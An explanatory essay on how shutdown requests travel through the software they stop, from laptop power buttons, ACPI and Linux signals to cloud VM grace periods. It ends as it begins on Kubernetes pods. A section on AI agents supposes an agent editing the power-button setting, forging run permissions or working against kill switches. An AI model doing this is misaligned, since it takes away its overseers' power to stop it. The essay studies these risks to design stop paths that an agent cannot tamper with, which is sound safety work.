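# Shutdown requests that pass through the software they are meant to stop

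## What a shutdown request is

A shutdown request is a message asking software to stop itself or something it runs. It takes effect only if the software acts on it, whereas a power cut stops a machine without its software having to do anything. People almost always use a request, whether they are shutting down a computer from a menu or ending a program on a remote rented server. The choice between a request and a power cut hardly matters while the software is working properly. It matters a lot when the software has frozen, and even more when the software can alter whatever carries the request.

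### One laptop, stopped in three ways

A brief press of an ordinary laptop's power button sends a signal to the operating system instead of cutting the power. The operating system, which manages the machine's hardware and runs its other programs, then does whatever its settings prescribe. The UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification*, part of the standard through which operating systems control a computer's power, leaves the outcome to "software policy or user settings". *My power button does not work in Windows*, by the laptop maker XMG, lists the choices in Windows as sleep, hibernate, shut down and do nothing, with sleep as the default. For a short press to switch the laptop off, the button and its wiring must work, and the operating system must be working well enough to detect the signal, be set to shut down in response, and finish closing programs and files. Some laptops also need an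 extra driver, a small program that connects Windows to the button, before Windows responds to a press at all.

Holding down a laptop's power button for four seconds, the default, makes power-control circuitry force the machine off, whatever the operating system is doing and even if it has crashed. Intel specifies for its Core processors that this "does not depend on any particular response from the processor", nor on one from any other subsystem. It requires a working button, a timer, the circuit that switches the main supply, and the small amount of standby power that runs that circuit.

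On many laptops, a forced power-off also depends on firmware, which is software stored in a device's own chips that runs beneath or beside the operating system. Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, are an example. Chromium's *Chrome OS Power Buttons*, from the open-source project behind that system, gives the time for a forced power-off as eight seconds. According to a comment in the source code, four seconds was too short for ChromeOS to get through its lock and logout screens, so Chromium developers had the embedded controller, a small chip between the button and the main circuitry, stretch the signal. The controller passes on a short pulse, stops the signal until four seconds have passed, and resumes it only if the user is still pressing. The four-second timer that receives the signal therefore starts four seconds late. If the controller's firmware hung at the wrong moment,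 the long press could fail.

The third way is to take away all the power. Unplugging the charger is not enough, because the battery takes over. Similarly, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that on-site backup power can keep a data center running after its grid connection is gone. Unplugging the charger and removing the battery stops everything except the clock, which has its own small battery, and nothing else has to work for the machine to stop.

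But many laptops have the battery sealed inside, so even this method can depend on a circuit. Chromium's *Keyboard-Controlled Reset Circuit* describes an optional cut-off for such machines. The user unplugs the charger while holding the power key and F3 for at least ten seconds, and a control wire disconnects the battery inside its pack. Emergency resets on other makes also take more than unplugging the machine. *Emergency power resets on Lenovo, HP, Dell, and Acer laptops* (Chen, 2025) lists resets for laptops that won't charge. On a Lenovo, the user unplugs everything and pushes a paper clip into a pinhole for 15 seconds.

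A short press of the power button is a shutdown request, and removing the charger and battery is a power cut. A long press is between the two but much closer to a power cut, because it doesn't depend on the operating system. It still needs a working circuit and often working firmware, and it leaves part of the machine powered so that the button can start it again.

### The four parts of a stop path

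A *stop path* is everything a stop depends on, from the decision to stop until somebody knows that the machine has stopped. It has four parts. The trigger is whatever starts the process, such as a finger on a button or a typed command. The channel carries the trigger to the acting part, which halts the machine. Confirmation is the report back that the machine has stopped.

| | Short press | Long press | All power removed |
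|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A tap on the button | A hold of four seconds or more | Someone pulls the charger and the battery |
| Channel | A signal to the operating system | A signal to the power circuit, on some models by way of firmware | None |
| Acting part | The operating system | The power circuit | None; the supply is gone |
| Confirmation | Screen and fan go off | Screen and fan go off | The battery lies on the table |

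People often forget that a shutdown has to be confirmed. A dark screen is weak evidence, because tapping the power button on a ChromeOS device in tablet mode turns the screen off but leaves the machine running. A long press can mislead too. Microsoft's *Force a shutdown and restart your Surface* tells owners of its Surface computers to hold the button for about 20 seconds, after which the machine has shut down and started again. Someone standing next to the computer will notice the restart, but an operator in another city relies on a status message written by software. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists how anyone will verify the intervention among the questions that an order to stop an AI system may have to settle.

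The Chromebook reset circuit is an example of trustworthy confirmation that a reset happened. The embedded controller always starts in read-only firmware. Before it switches to firmware that an update could have altered, it sets a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit. Only the reset keys on the keyboard can clear that bit. If the bit is clear when the main processor reads it, the controller has been reset and is still running its trusted read-only firmware. Faulty or hostile firmware in the controller cannot fake this, because it cannot clear the bit.

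The definition covers only what happens after somebody has decided to stop the machine. Who may decide, and on what evidence, is a separate question. Perez (2026) treats it as the larger one in *The Law of Stop*, which describes stopping as a legal and institutional practice for which the technology only sets the limits. Either a sound stop path or the authority to use it can exist without the other.

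### What could prevent the stop

Server engineers distinguish between *in-band* and *out-of-band* access. A stop path is in-band if it runs through the system being stopped, or through other systems that it can change. A stop path is out-of-band if it runs through separate hardware, power or network that the system cannot change. An administrator who logs in to a server and types a shutdown command is working in-band, because the server's operating system must accept the login and carry out the command. Many server boards also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the server on and off remotely. An administrator who reaches this controller over its own network connection is working out-of-band.

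We can sort most cases by asking two questions. The first, about reliability, is which component could prevent the stop by failing or being changed. The second, about control, is whether the software being stopped can change that component.

On Linux, the operating system on most servers, a software setting determines what a short press of the power button does. Red Hat's *Changing the power button behavior* shows that anyone with administrative access can change it by editing one line in one file, and Debian's manual page for those settings lists "ignore" among the permitted values. The button can also stop working without any malice. In August 2026, *openEuler 25.09*, a repair record for a Linux system of that name, described a computer whose power button did nothing at the login screen. The main settings file set the button to turn the computer off, but a second file that took precedence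 set it to "ignore". A short press may therefore do nothing if the operating system fails or if a program with administrative rights changes the setting.

The long press does better on both halves of the test, though how much better varies with the machine. Intel lets the startup firmware set how long the user must hold the button, so the result depends partly on whether the running system can rewrite that firmware. *[x86-power-control]: press the power button for a long time*, a mailing-list thread among server developers, concerns a long press that no longer forced the power off. Software on the management controller had taken over the line that used to pass the button's signal straight through. The server's operating system had changed nothing, but a component outside it had still blocked the stop, so the test has to cover failure as well as control.

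Most real stop paths lie somewhere between in-band and out-of-band. Management controllers, for example, are only partly separate from the servers they manage. According to IBM's *Managing BMC-based systems*, an administrator can reach the controller through an independent connection, but the tool that sends it commands also runs on the server's own operating system. This second route weakens the separation, and how much depends on which commands the controller accepts through it. Firmware can also determine what "off" means. Dasharo's *NovaCustom EC test documentation* describes laptops that keep a little power on after a shutdown on the charger but none after a shutdown on battery, because the embedded controller switches the supply lines differently in the two cases.

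Whether a stop is in-band or out-of-band also depends on what it is meant to stop. When the operating system forcibly ends a process, which is a running program, the process cannot block it. The stop is therefore out-of-band for that process, provided the process has no power over the operating system. For the machine as a whole, the same stop is in-band. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, and many can share one physical computer. The host software underneath can end a virtual machine whose operating system has frozen completely, but only if the host software itself is working.

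### Distinctions that cut across this one

Three other pairs of words often stand in for dependence on the stopped system, and none of them measures it.

A graceful stop gives software time to save its work and close its files. An abrupt stop gives it none, which is why the eight-second hold on a Chromebook can lose data. An abrupt stop can still depend on software. For example, an operating system can kill a process without warning, but only if the operating system itself is working. Abrupt stops are not always safer, because some equipment does more harm when it suddenly loses power than when it shuts down in an orderly way. The safe state of such equipment, meaning the condition in which it does least harm when stopped, is not the unpowered one.

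Distance doesn't show whether a path is independent of the system it is meant to stop, either. An administrator on another continent can cut a server's power through its management controller, and that path is still largely out-of-band. Someone tapping the power button on a Chromebook in laptop mode is centimeters away, but ChromeOS ignores taps in that mode. Paths can also be mixed. Many management controllers can send the operating system a shutdown request instead of cutting the power. The request then travels through a separate channel, but the part that acts on it is inside the system that is supposed to stop, so the path is no more independent than that last step.

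The contrast between hardware and software misleads people most, because a button looks like a switch. On XMG laptops with the power button in the corner of the keyboard, the embedded controller's firmware discards any press shorter than one second, to guard against accidental presses. A one-second press goes to Windows, which responds according to its settings, and holding the button for five seconds or more forces the machine off. The same button therefore has three effects, two of which depend on software. The management controller is the opposite case. It is a computer that runs its own software and receives commands as messages, but it does switch off the power.

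### When the software is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many actions on a task with little supervision. Perez separates the model from the program that runs it. To send an email, the model only produces the text of a request, and the program sends the email using credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to an account or service. If a model writes an objection to its own shutdown, that text has no effect by itself, and an operator can still end the program or revoke its credentials.

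The problem arises when the program's permissions include the stop path. An agent with an administrator's command line on a Linux machine could edit the power-button file as easily as a person could. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on "controls that the agent cannot alter, disable, or circumvent", which amounts to the second half of the test above. The first half is still needed because a control that the agent cannot tamper with can still break down.

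Some systems *stop by default*, meaning they halt unless they keep receiving permission to run. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a version for data-center chips in which the system runs only if a message arrives every minute. A broken channel therefore stops the system, whereas in an ordinary stop path it would prevent the stop. This is safer if the danger lies in the system running on, but a nuisance if the system was doing something useful. The test still applies, because a system that could forge the permission, or switch off the part that checks for it, could keep running after permission was withdrawn.

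These questions are pressing in 2026 because agents now carry out tasks with real permissions, and Perez argues that a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanisms meant to halt it and work against them. Lawmakers have responded with proposals for AI kill switches. The engineering may be easy for a single site. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, told Hall, but he called doing it on a global scale almost impossible. The strongest AI systems run across many computers at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that they have no single plug to pull.

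## How the power switch became a message to the operating system

Large computers of the 1960s had a control that worked almost like pulling a single plug. IBM's System/360 mainframes, room-sized machines announced in April 1964, had two power-off controls on their consoles. *Iconic consoles of the IBM System/360 mainframes, 55 years old* (2019) describes an ordinary Power Off button, next to the controls for turning the machine on and loading it, and a separate Emergency Power Off knob. According to IBM's manual for one model, quoted in Retroist's *What does the Big Red Button on IBM mainframes do?*, pulling the knob turned off all power beyond the point where the supply entered each cabinet, for every unit in the system and every unit that could be switched onto it. The knob then stayed out until maintenance staff reset it.

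On a mailing list for IBM users, Shields recalled that these machines had the knob in case of fire, vandalism or clothing getting caught in the equipment, especially neckties in the printers.

The emergency pull cut the power, and software could not block it. But people could set off emergency switches by accident. Keith, another user on the list, recalled an IBM computer whose early models had a rocker switch on the side of the cabinet. People had turned the machine off several times by brushing against the switch, so IBM sent out a plastic shroud and super glue to attach it. Large data centers still have emergency power-off buttons, and accidental shutdowns are still a worry.

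An ordinary shutdown took more care. The instructions for a later mainframe, *System/370 Model 195*, tell the operator to issue two commands to the operating system, WRITELOG and HALT, before starting to turn the machine off. The operator carried out this orderly part of the shutdown without using the power switch.

Early personal computers mostly did away with the shutdown procedure but still had a power switch. The IBM PC of 1981 had a large switch on its side that disconnected the power supply from the mains. Nearly all devices worked this way at the time. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Power Switch Labeling for Medical and Other Devices* recounts that when standards bodies established the international power symbols in 1973, most devices had one mechanical switch, two states, and no power consumption when off.

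A mains switch gives the operating system no warning. If the user flipped it while a program was writing to the disk, the file could be damaged, and the risk grew as operating systems began to hold more unwritten data in memory. Windows 95 dealt with this by having the user choose "Shut Down" from a menu first. Windows then finished its writing and displayed a message that it was now safe to turn off the computer, and the user switched off the power.

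### A power supply that the motherboard can switch

Intel's ATX design of 1995 removed the need for that last step. An ATX power supply stays connected to the mains and always provides a small standby current. The motherboard, the computer's main circuit board, turns the larger outputs on and off through a control wire. The button on the front of the case, which used to carry the mains current, is now a "soft" switch, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory defines as one that sends a signal instead of changing the power directly.

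Once a signal could switch the power supply, something other than a person pressing the button could send it. The operating system could save everything and then turn the machine off. A clock could turn it on at night. A network card running on standby current could watch for a special message and start the computer, which let a company's technicians update hundreds of office machines after everyone had gone home.

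Energy saving was another reason to give the operating system control over power. Intel and Microsoft had introduced Advanced Power Management (APM) in 1992, mainly to make laptop batteries last longer. Under APM, the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, did much of the work. It used timers to detect when the machine was idle, but ten minutes without a keystroke could mean that the user had left or was giving a talk from slides. Microsoft (1996) complained that such power management "can lack coordination with the operating system and applications", and promised that a presentation program would be able to request that the display stay on.

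The replacement was the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface, or ACPI. Intel, Microsoft and Toshiba released a draft on April 1, 1996. Version 1.0 is dated December of that year, and Microsoft (1997) announced its publication on January 6, after more than 70 companies had helped develop it. ACPI moved power decisions from the firmware to the operating system, which has information from the user, the programs and the hardware.

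The companies wanted PCs to behave like televisions, ready immediately and never fully off. Microsoft's announcement of the draft described an "apparent off" state in which a PC would use little energy but still respond to faxes, voice mail and e-mail. According to Microsoft's *OnNow Power Management*, which describes the wider initiative that included ACPI, pressing the button indicates "that the current work session is over", and the computer goes to sleep while appearing to be off.

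The UEFI Forum's *Introduction* to the standard gives an example that shows how much the meaning of the button had changed. A telephone-answering program tells the operating system that it is waiting for calls and must be able to wake and answer within one second. When the user presses "off", the system picks the deepest sleep that still lets the program answer in time. The computer sleeps instead of turning off because the press is now only one of several things that the operating system takes into account.

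### The states between on and off

ACPI defines four global states, numbered G0 to G3, and a finer set numbered S0 to S5. Intel's *PCH and System Power States* describes which parts of a PC stay powered in each state on machines with Intel chipsets, the supporting chips whose jobs include controlling power.

| State | What it means | What still has power | How the machine starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
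| G0 (S0), working | Programs are running | Whatever is in use | Already running |
| G1 (S1 to S4), sleeping | The processor runs nothing, but the user's work is kept | Less and less from S1 to S4 | The button or another wake event |
| G2 (S5), soft off | Nothing is kept and the machine must boot afresh | The circuits needed to restart | The button or a remote start |
| G3, mechanical off | The plug is out or a mechanical switch is open | Only the clock, from its own battery | Power has to return first |

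The four sleeping states range from S1 to S4, and the deeper ones use less energy but take longer to wake from. In S1 the machine loses only the processor's caches, which are small stores of recently used data. In S2 the processor loses power. In S3 almost everything except the memory loses power. In S4, commonly known as hibernation, the computer copies the contents of its memory to disk and turns off nearly all its devices.

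According to the UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping*, S4 and S5 are nearly identical at the hardware level. They differ in whether the machine has saved its work. Someone looking at a dark, silent computer therefore can't tell whether its programs have ended or will resume where they left off when someone next presses the power button. This difference is important if the computer was stopped in order to end a particular program.

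Parts of a machine in soft off may still have power, and the UEFI Forum warns that the machine is not safe to take apart in this state. The indicator light is usually dark in both soft off and mechanical off, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so it seldom shows which state the machine is in. The laboratory wanted manufacturers to use rocker switches only where "off" meant zero power, so that people could tell what a switch did from its shape.

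A machine in mechanical off, unlike one in soft off, cannot wake, because the circuits that would respond have no power. This state ends when power returns. On Intel's chipsets, a stored setting helps determine whether the computer then boots or waits in soft off for someone to press the button. An operator who cuts the power at the wall and later restores it may therefore find the machine running again.

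### One short press, step by step

We can follow a single press from the button to the power supply using the UEFI Forum's hardware specification and Intel's datasheet for its current Core processors. In this example, the computer is set to shut down when the button is pressed.

1. The button changes the voltage on a wire. Intel's circuit ignores anything shorter than 16 milliseconds, because metal contacts bounce when they close, and it guarantees to detect a press of 18 milliseconds.
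2. The hardware sets a status bit recording that somebody pressed the button. If the operating system has also set a matching enable bit, the hardware raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor break off and run a particular piece of the operating system. Without the enable bit, the press produces no interrupt.
3. The operating system clears the status bit and looks up what the user's settings prescribe.
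4. It closes programs and files, then runs a short routine supplied by the computer's manufacturer. The routine can, for example, tell the embedded controller which power state is coming. The operating system also writes any data still waiting in memory to the disk.
5. It writes the code for S5 into a control register, a small store inside the chipset that governs the hardware, and sets a bit there called SLP_EN, for "sleep enable".
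6. The hardware reacts to that bit by dropping the signals that keep the processor, the memory and other circuits supplied with power.

The write in step 5 stops the machine. Choosing "Shut Down" from a menu leads to the same write without a button press, and host software can send the same button event to a virtual machine, which has no physical button. If a button press never leads to the write, the computer keeps running. Hardware handles the beginning and end of the path, but steps 3 to 5 depend on the operating system.

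ACPI's designers allowed for a malfunctioning operating system. The status bit is at a fixed address, so a partly crashed system may still be able to read it without other drivers. If the system is too damaged to run the manufacturer's preparation routine reliably, it can skip the routine and write to the register directly. The UEFI Forum therefore tells hardware makers not to rely on the routine alone to reach soft off. These measures make a short press more likely to work, but some part of the operating system still has to run.

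Firmware can also receive the button press before the operating system does. Reinauer (2011) explained this in *what happened when power button is pressed*, a reply on the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source replacement for a PC's startup firmware. An operating system that uses ACPI usually receives the event directly. Otherwise the press can trigger a different interrupt, which goes to the firmware, and the firmware can switch the machine off immediately. For example, in an older exchange on the same list, *EPIA-M, linuxbios + power button*, minnich (2003) quoted a user whose computer turned off instantly under its original firmware. With LinuxBIOS, as coreboot was then called, he had to hold the button for four seconds.

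### The four-second override

A long press of the power button turns off a computer whose operating system has frozen. ACPI calls this the power-button override, and the UEFI Forum describes it as a backup that is useful on machines without a mechanical off switch. The override takes the machine only as far as soft off.

Intel's version of the power-button override doesn't wait for the processor, and it works from the running state and every sleeping state. After the default four-second hold, the chip may take about 1.3 seconds more to begin the transition. Startup firmware can change the length of the hold in the register field PM_CFG2.PBOP. Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage*, which covers an earlier chipset, gives the same range as the current datasheet, 4 to 14 seconds.

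That range makes the configurable register less worrying. Firmware that set the field to its maximum would make the user wait ten seconds longer, but no documented value disables the override. The practical danger is that someone who has learned to hold the button for four seconds may let go at five and conclude that the override is broken.

The time a user must hold the button varies even without tampering. Intel's specification for one of its older desktop boards lists a "fail safe power-off" after more than four seconds, while *Power Management*, from another Intel board's manual, gives more than six. Intel's current chips also extend the time to nine or ten seconds just after a normal shutdown, when the circuits are still settling. A user who presses the button then probably wants to turn the computer back on, and may keep holding it because nothing happens. With the usual four-second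 timer, the machine would turn off just as the user was trying to start it.

Intel's chip goes further when the processor signals that it is dangerously hot. It skips the normal shutdown sequence and starts cutting the power within a microsecond. According to the datasheet, parts near an overheating processor may no longer work properly, so a shutdown that waited for their replies might never finish.

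In September 2008, a user reported a computer on which the override did not behave as the standard requires (Paprocki, 2008, *ACPI "Soft-off" power button only rebooting system, not powering off*, Linux kernel mailing list). Holding the button for four seconds turned the machine off under Windows XP and during the startup tests. Under Linux it only rebooted the machine, even after Linux had halted and was no longer running.

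The replies disagreed about the cause. Pavel Machek, a kernel developer, called the BIOS broken, because a four-second hold should power the machine down regardless of the operating system. Another reader asked how the BIOS could be at fault when the button worked under Windows. Simon Farnsworth answered that manufacturers test their firmware against Windows and patch it until it works there, and that this BIOS was probably reacting to how Linux set up the hardware. Bill Davidsen suggested that Linux might be accidentally turning on a feature intended for rebooting machines that have no reset button. Bodo Eggert thought the real override might need a hold of about eight seconds. Nobody in the thread confirmed a cause or a fix.

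This is one owner's account of one machine, so it doesn't show how common the fault was. The halted system is the most informative case because Linux was no longer running and could not have been intercepting the press. If Farnsworth was right, Linux had left some setting in the hardware that changed what the firmware did later. The operating system would then have altered its own emergency stop without anyone intending it. The override was supposed to be independent of the operating system, and Paprocki found the problem only by holding the button under several systems.

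### A car that needed a long press

Cars went through a similar change. Turning a metal key to the off position broke the ignition circuit, whereas the start button of a keyless car sends a request to an electronic control unit. If an accidental press shut off the engine on a highway, the driver would lose power assistance for the steering and, before long, the brakes. Several manufacturers therefore required a long press to stop the engine while the car was moving, much as computer makers had done.

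On August 28, 2009, a Lexus ES 350 lent by a dealer accelerated out of control near San Diego, California. The crash killed the driver, an off-duty highway patrol officer named Mark Saylor, and three members of his family. Investigators concluded that an ill-fitting floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. To stop the engine while the car was moving, the driver had to hold down the start button for about three seconds. Nobody knows whether Saylor tried. A car at 100 miles per hour travels more than 130 meters in that time, and a driver who releases the button too early has to hold it for the full three seconds again.

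In December 2011 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed a common standard for keyless cars that would let drivers stop the engine by pressing the button for half a second. The agency accepted a greater risk of accidental stops so that a frightened driver could work the control without instructions.

There is no evidence that the Lexus's electronics would have ignored a three-second press. The weak part of the stop path was the trigger, which required the driver to know an unusual gesture and keep it up in an emergency. A test that looks only for components that might fail or be tampered with would pass this design, so the test should also include the person who has to use the control. A four-second hold is reasonable for a frozen computer on a desk, where waiting does no harm and an accidental power-off can destroy work, but a similar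 hold is a poor choice where every second of delay adds to the danger.

### A phone that only looked off

The difficulty in the Lexus was at the start of the stop path, but the confirmation at the end can also be faked. In January 2022, ZecOps, a mobile security company, showed an iPhone that appeared to be off while it was still running. The user went through the usual steps and saw the power-off slider, then the spinning wheel, then a black screen. The phone did not ring, vibrate or react to touch, but its camera and microphone still worked, and someone elsewhere could watch and listen through them. When the user later "turned on" the phone, the Apple logo appeared as it does in a normal start.

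This was a proof of concept on a phone that the company already controlled, and it is not evidence that ordinary iPhones fail to turn off. It does show that a user can't rely on the screen to know whether a phone has turned off. Software draws the slider, the wheel and the logo and blanks the screen, so an attacker who controls that software can produce all of these signs without shutting the phone down.

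Older machines gave better evidence that they were off, almost by accident. When a user turned off an early PC at its mains switch, the fan and disk stopped, and the position of the switch showed that the supply was disconnected. A phone has no fan, and its battery is sealed inside. PC makers offered "apparent off" as a convenience in 1996, and a user who could not tell it from the real thing lost nothing as long as the software could be trusted. If the software is in doubt, the evidence has to come from something it can't control, such as an instrument that measures the current drawn from the battery or a receiver that picks up the phone's radio signals.

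## How operating systems, clouds and container clusters handle a stop

Most programs on servers run several layers above the power supply. A typical one is a process under an operating system, the operating system runs in a virtual machine, and the virtual machine shares a cloud company's physical computer with other customers' machines. There may also be an *orchestrator*, software that starts, restarts and moves programs across many machines to match a declared target. An operator can aim a stop at any of these layers, and the result depends on who can delay, refuse or undo it there.

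### Ending one program

On Linux and other Unix systems, an operator ends a process by sending it a signal, a numbered message delivered by the kernel (the core of the operating system). SIGTERM, the terminate signal, is a shutdown request, while SIGKILL, the kill signal, is a forced stop.

Each process has a setting for each signal, which *signal(7)*, the Linux manual page on signals, calls a disposition. By default, the kernel ends the process when SIGTERM arrives. But the programmer can supply a handler, a piece of code that runs instead. A good handler saves the program's work, closes its network connections and exits, though nothing forces it to exit. A program can also ignore the signal, often harmlessly. *Signals*, a tutorial on the Linux command line, notes that an interactive Bash shell, the program in which many people type their commands, ignores SIGTERM by default.

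A process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, according to Debian's copy of the manual, so the kernel ends the process without running any more of its code. Only the kernel can refuse the request, since it lets ordinary users signal their own processes but not other people's.

Even SIGKILL doesn't always work immediately. When a process reads from a disk, the kernel puts it to sleep until the device responds. During some of these waits, the kernel holds back every signal because the device may still be copying data into memory that the kernel could give to another program if the process ended. The wait normally lasts milliseconds, but if the disk has failed or a network file server has become unreachable, it can last until the device recovers or somebody restarts the computer. In 2008, Linux added a type of wait that a fatal signal can interrupt, but not every driver uses it.

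A kill also affects only the process it is aimed at, so any other processes which that one started can keep running. Supervising software can also restart a killed process. On most Linux systems, a program named systemd starts and supervises the background services. If a service's settings include "Restart=always", systemd starts it again after a kill. The service stays stopped if an administrator uses systemd's own stop command, because that command changes what systemd is supposed to keep running.

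### Holding up a system shutdown

Shutting down a Linux system mostly means sending the same two signals to every process. Systemd signals each service to stop, waits up to 90 seconds by default, and kills whatever is still running. Before this begins, a program can hold back the shutdown with an inhibitor lock.

systemd's *Inhibitor Locks* describes two main kinds. A "delay" lock postpones the shutdown until the program releases it or a time limit runs out, five seconds by default. This gives a program time to save a file but doesn't let it hold the machine up indefinitely. A "block" lock has no time limit, and a shutdown request fails for as long as the program holds one. Debian's *systemd-inhibit* gives the example of recording an optical disc, which an interruption would ruin. A program can also take over the handling of the power key, which is how a desktop can show a menu when the user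 presses the button.

A user with enough privileges can override a block lock. Debian's *INHIBITOR_LOCKS.md*, a newer version of the same document, adds a "block-weak" lock that has no effect on requests from root, the administrator's account. Root has to override an ordinary block lock deliberately. Killing the program that holds a lock also gets around it, because systemd releases the lock when the program ends.

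Windows relies more on the user. When someone chooses to shut down, Windows checks whether each program with a window is ready for the session to end. A program can reply no and register a short reason, such as that it is still saving. If a program replies no or doesn't respond within about five seconds, Windows lists the programs delaying the shutdown and lets the user shut down anyway or go back. An administrator can skip this check by running the shutdown command with an option that forces programs to close.

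These mechanisms exist mainly to prevent accidents, and on both systems a person with the right permissions can overrule the program. They matter more on an unattended machine. If a block lock makes a remote shutdown command fail, the server keeps running, and the operator will find out only by checking the result.

### Stopping a virtual machine in the cloud

A customer who rents a virtual machine can't physically switch it off, so they send a stop command to the cloud company's API, a service through which programs give commands to other programs. The cloud's host software then passes a shutdown request to the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine. If the guest hasn't shut down by the end of a waiting time called the *grace period*, the host software stops the virtual machine by force.

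On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the request imitates a press of the power button. The guest responds by ending its services and shutting down, according to AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works*. (EC2 is Amazon's virtual machine service, and an instance is one such machine.) If the guest hasn't finished "within a few minutes", AWS performs a hard shutdown. AWS doesn't give an exact time limit, and customers cannot change it. *How does AWS know whether an EC2 instance rebooted "cleanly"?*, a question on AWS's support forum, describes a machine on which a customer had replaced the guest's usual response to the button with a custom procedure. AWS reset the machine about four minutes after the customer requested a reboot.

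Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* is more exact. The guest first receives a soft-off signal and has up to 120 seconds to shut down. Spot machines, which are cheaper because Google can take them back at any time, get 30 seconds. Google then sends a signal named after ACPI's mechanical off, but this doesn't cut power to the physical computer, which continues to serve other customers.

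On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the host software signals a driver inside the Linux guest, and the driver starts the same shutdown a logged-in user could start with a command. According to *Linux and Graceful Shutdowns*, an older Microsoft post, the guest has five minutes to shut down before Azure powers the machine off.

| | Amazon EC2 | Google Compute Engine | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the guest | A power-button event | A soft-off signal | A signal to a driver in the guest |
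| Default grace period | "A few minutes" | Up to 120 seconds, or 30 for spot machines | 5 minutes |
| How to skip the guest | An option on the stop command | A setting chosen in advance | An option on the power-off command |

All three companies now let customers skip the guest's shutdown. Azure has offered this since 2019, according to Microsoft's *Azure Virtual Machine PowerOff now available with fast shutdown* (2019), and the current command reference, Microsoft's *Virtual Machines*, shows that the option is off by default. AWS followed in July 2025. An AWS customer can add the option while an ordinary stop is in progress, but AWS's *Methods for stopping an instance* warns that the choice can't be reversed until that stop is over. Google Cloud's *Decrease Compute Engine instances shutdown time* allows customers to change the setting on an existing machine only while the machine is stopped.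 An operator whose machine is already misbehaving therefore can't turn the option on, and may have to wait the full two minutes.

A guest can therefore delay the stop until the grace period ends, but can't prevent it. The cloud can reject the request if the person making it lacks permission or if a protective setting is on. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* describes one such setting, termination protection, which prevents customers from permanently deleting an important machine by mistake. Someone with the right permission has to turn it off before the machine can be deleted.

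AWS also recommends stopping a machine through its API instead of typing a shutdown command inside the guest. The AWS documentation gives two reasons: the API route ends in a hard shutdown if the guest hangs, and it records who stopped the machine and when. Both are advantages of a stop path that runs outside the guest.

### How the cloud knows that a machine has stopped

The host software has little information about what a guest is doing during a shutdown. *Shutting down a virtual machine*, a Microsoft engineer's account of Hyper-V, the company's virtualization software, explains that operating systems have almost no way to report how far along they are. The guest also closes the component the host uses to monitor it. Hyper-V still displayed a progress bar, which the engineer called "100% fake". The bar advanced on a five-minute timer and jumped to the end if the virtual machine turned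 off.

If the timer ran out before the machine shut down, Hyper-V reported a failure and left the machine running. It often couldn't repeat the request, because the component that received requests had probably already closed. A shutdown request can therefore block a second one even when no one intends to resist it. The engineers considered imitating a power-button press instead, but users can set most operating systems to ignore the button.

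AWS has a "force stop" for machines that get stuck while stopping, usually because of a hardware fault. It tries an ordinary stop first, then forces the machine into the "stopped" state. AWS warns that in rare cases data can still reach the machine's disks or other shared resources after the stop. If an operator attaches the same disk to a replacement straight away, two machines could then be writing to it.

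The reported status can also lag behind the machine's actual state. Microsoft describes the power state shown in Azure as the machine's last known state. According to an AWS help page, machines with NVIDIA graphics processors, the chips commonly used for AI, can remain in the "stopping" state after the guest has finished shutting down, because AWS has extra cleanup to do.

### What the grace period protects

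A forced stop is more certain, but it is not the default because in nearly all shutdowns nothing is wrong with the software, and stopping it abruptly would do avoidable damage.

As with the mains switch on an early PC, a sudden stop can lose data still in memory, because operating systems write to disk in batches. When a program "saves" a file, the data may exist only in memory for some seconds, and a machine that stops in that interval loses it. A stop in the middle of a group of related writes can do more harm by leaving the disk inconsistent, for example if the system has recorded that a file exists but hasn't yet written its contents. Modern file systems and databases guard against this by keeping a log of changes that they can replay or undo when they restart. The log usually preserves the structure of the data, but it can't recover work that never reached the disk.

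AWS warns that when a stop skips the guest operating system, data in memory may not reach the disk, writes in progress may be lost, and shutdown scripts may not run. A shutdown script might move a customer's session to another server or upload the last of the logs, which investigators may need to learn why somebody stopped the machine.

Some work needs far more than two minutes to finish. Google Cloud's *About graceful shutdown* describes an optional period of up to six hours before the ordinary shutdown begins, intended for jobs such as long scientific calculations, database transactions and multiplayer games. The period is off by default, and customers who turn it on can still end it early, from inside the guest or with an option on the stop command. During the period, the machine keeps running its programs, and customers can't reset or suspend it. An operator who doesn't know how to end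 the period early could wait hours for a machine that is doing harm to stop.

Skipping the grace period is easiest to justify when another machine has a copy of everything. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown when stopping or terminating instances* (2025) gives the example of a group of servers that store the same data. If one fails, the customer wants a replacement to take over as quickly as possible, and waiting for the failed server to shut down gracefully prolongs the interruption. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances* (2025), published the following month, describes a compromise for deleting machines, in which AWS tries a graceful shutdown first and uses force after a timeout. Customers no longer have to wait for AWS staff to clear a stuck machine.

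Requesting a stop before forcing one is a good rule for software that is only slow or broken, as long as the wait has a limit. It is less suitable for software that is doing damage, because SIGTERM gives the program advance notice of the shutdown and the program can continue throughout the grace period.

### Deleting a program from a cluster

Large services run on clusters, groups of machines that an orchestrator manages together. The most widely used orchestrator is Kubernetes, an open-source system that began at Google. It runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and separate it from other programs on the same operating system. A *pod* is a group of one or more containers that run together, and a *node* is a machine in the cluster. A program called the kubelet runs on every node and manages the pods there, while a central control plane keeps records and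 makes decisions for the whole cluster.

Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* sets out what happens when an operator deletes a pod.

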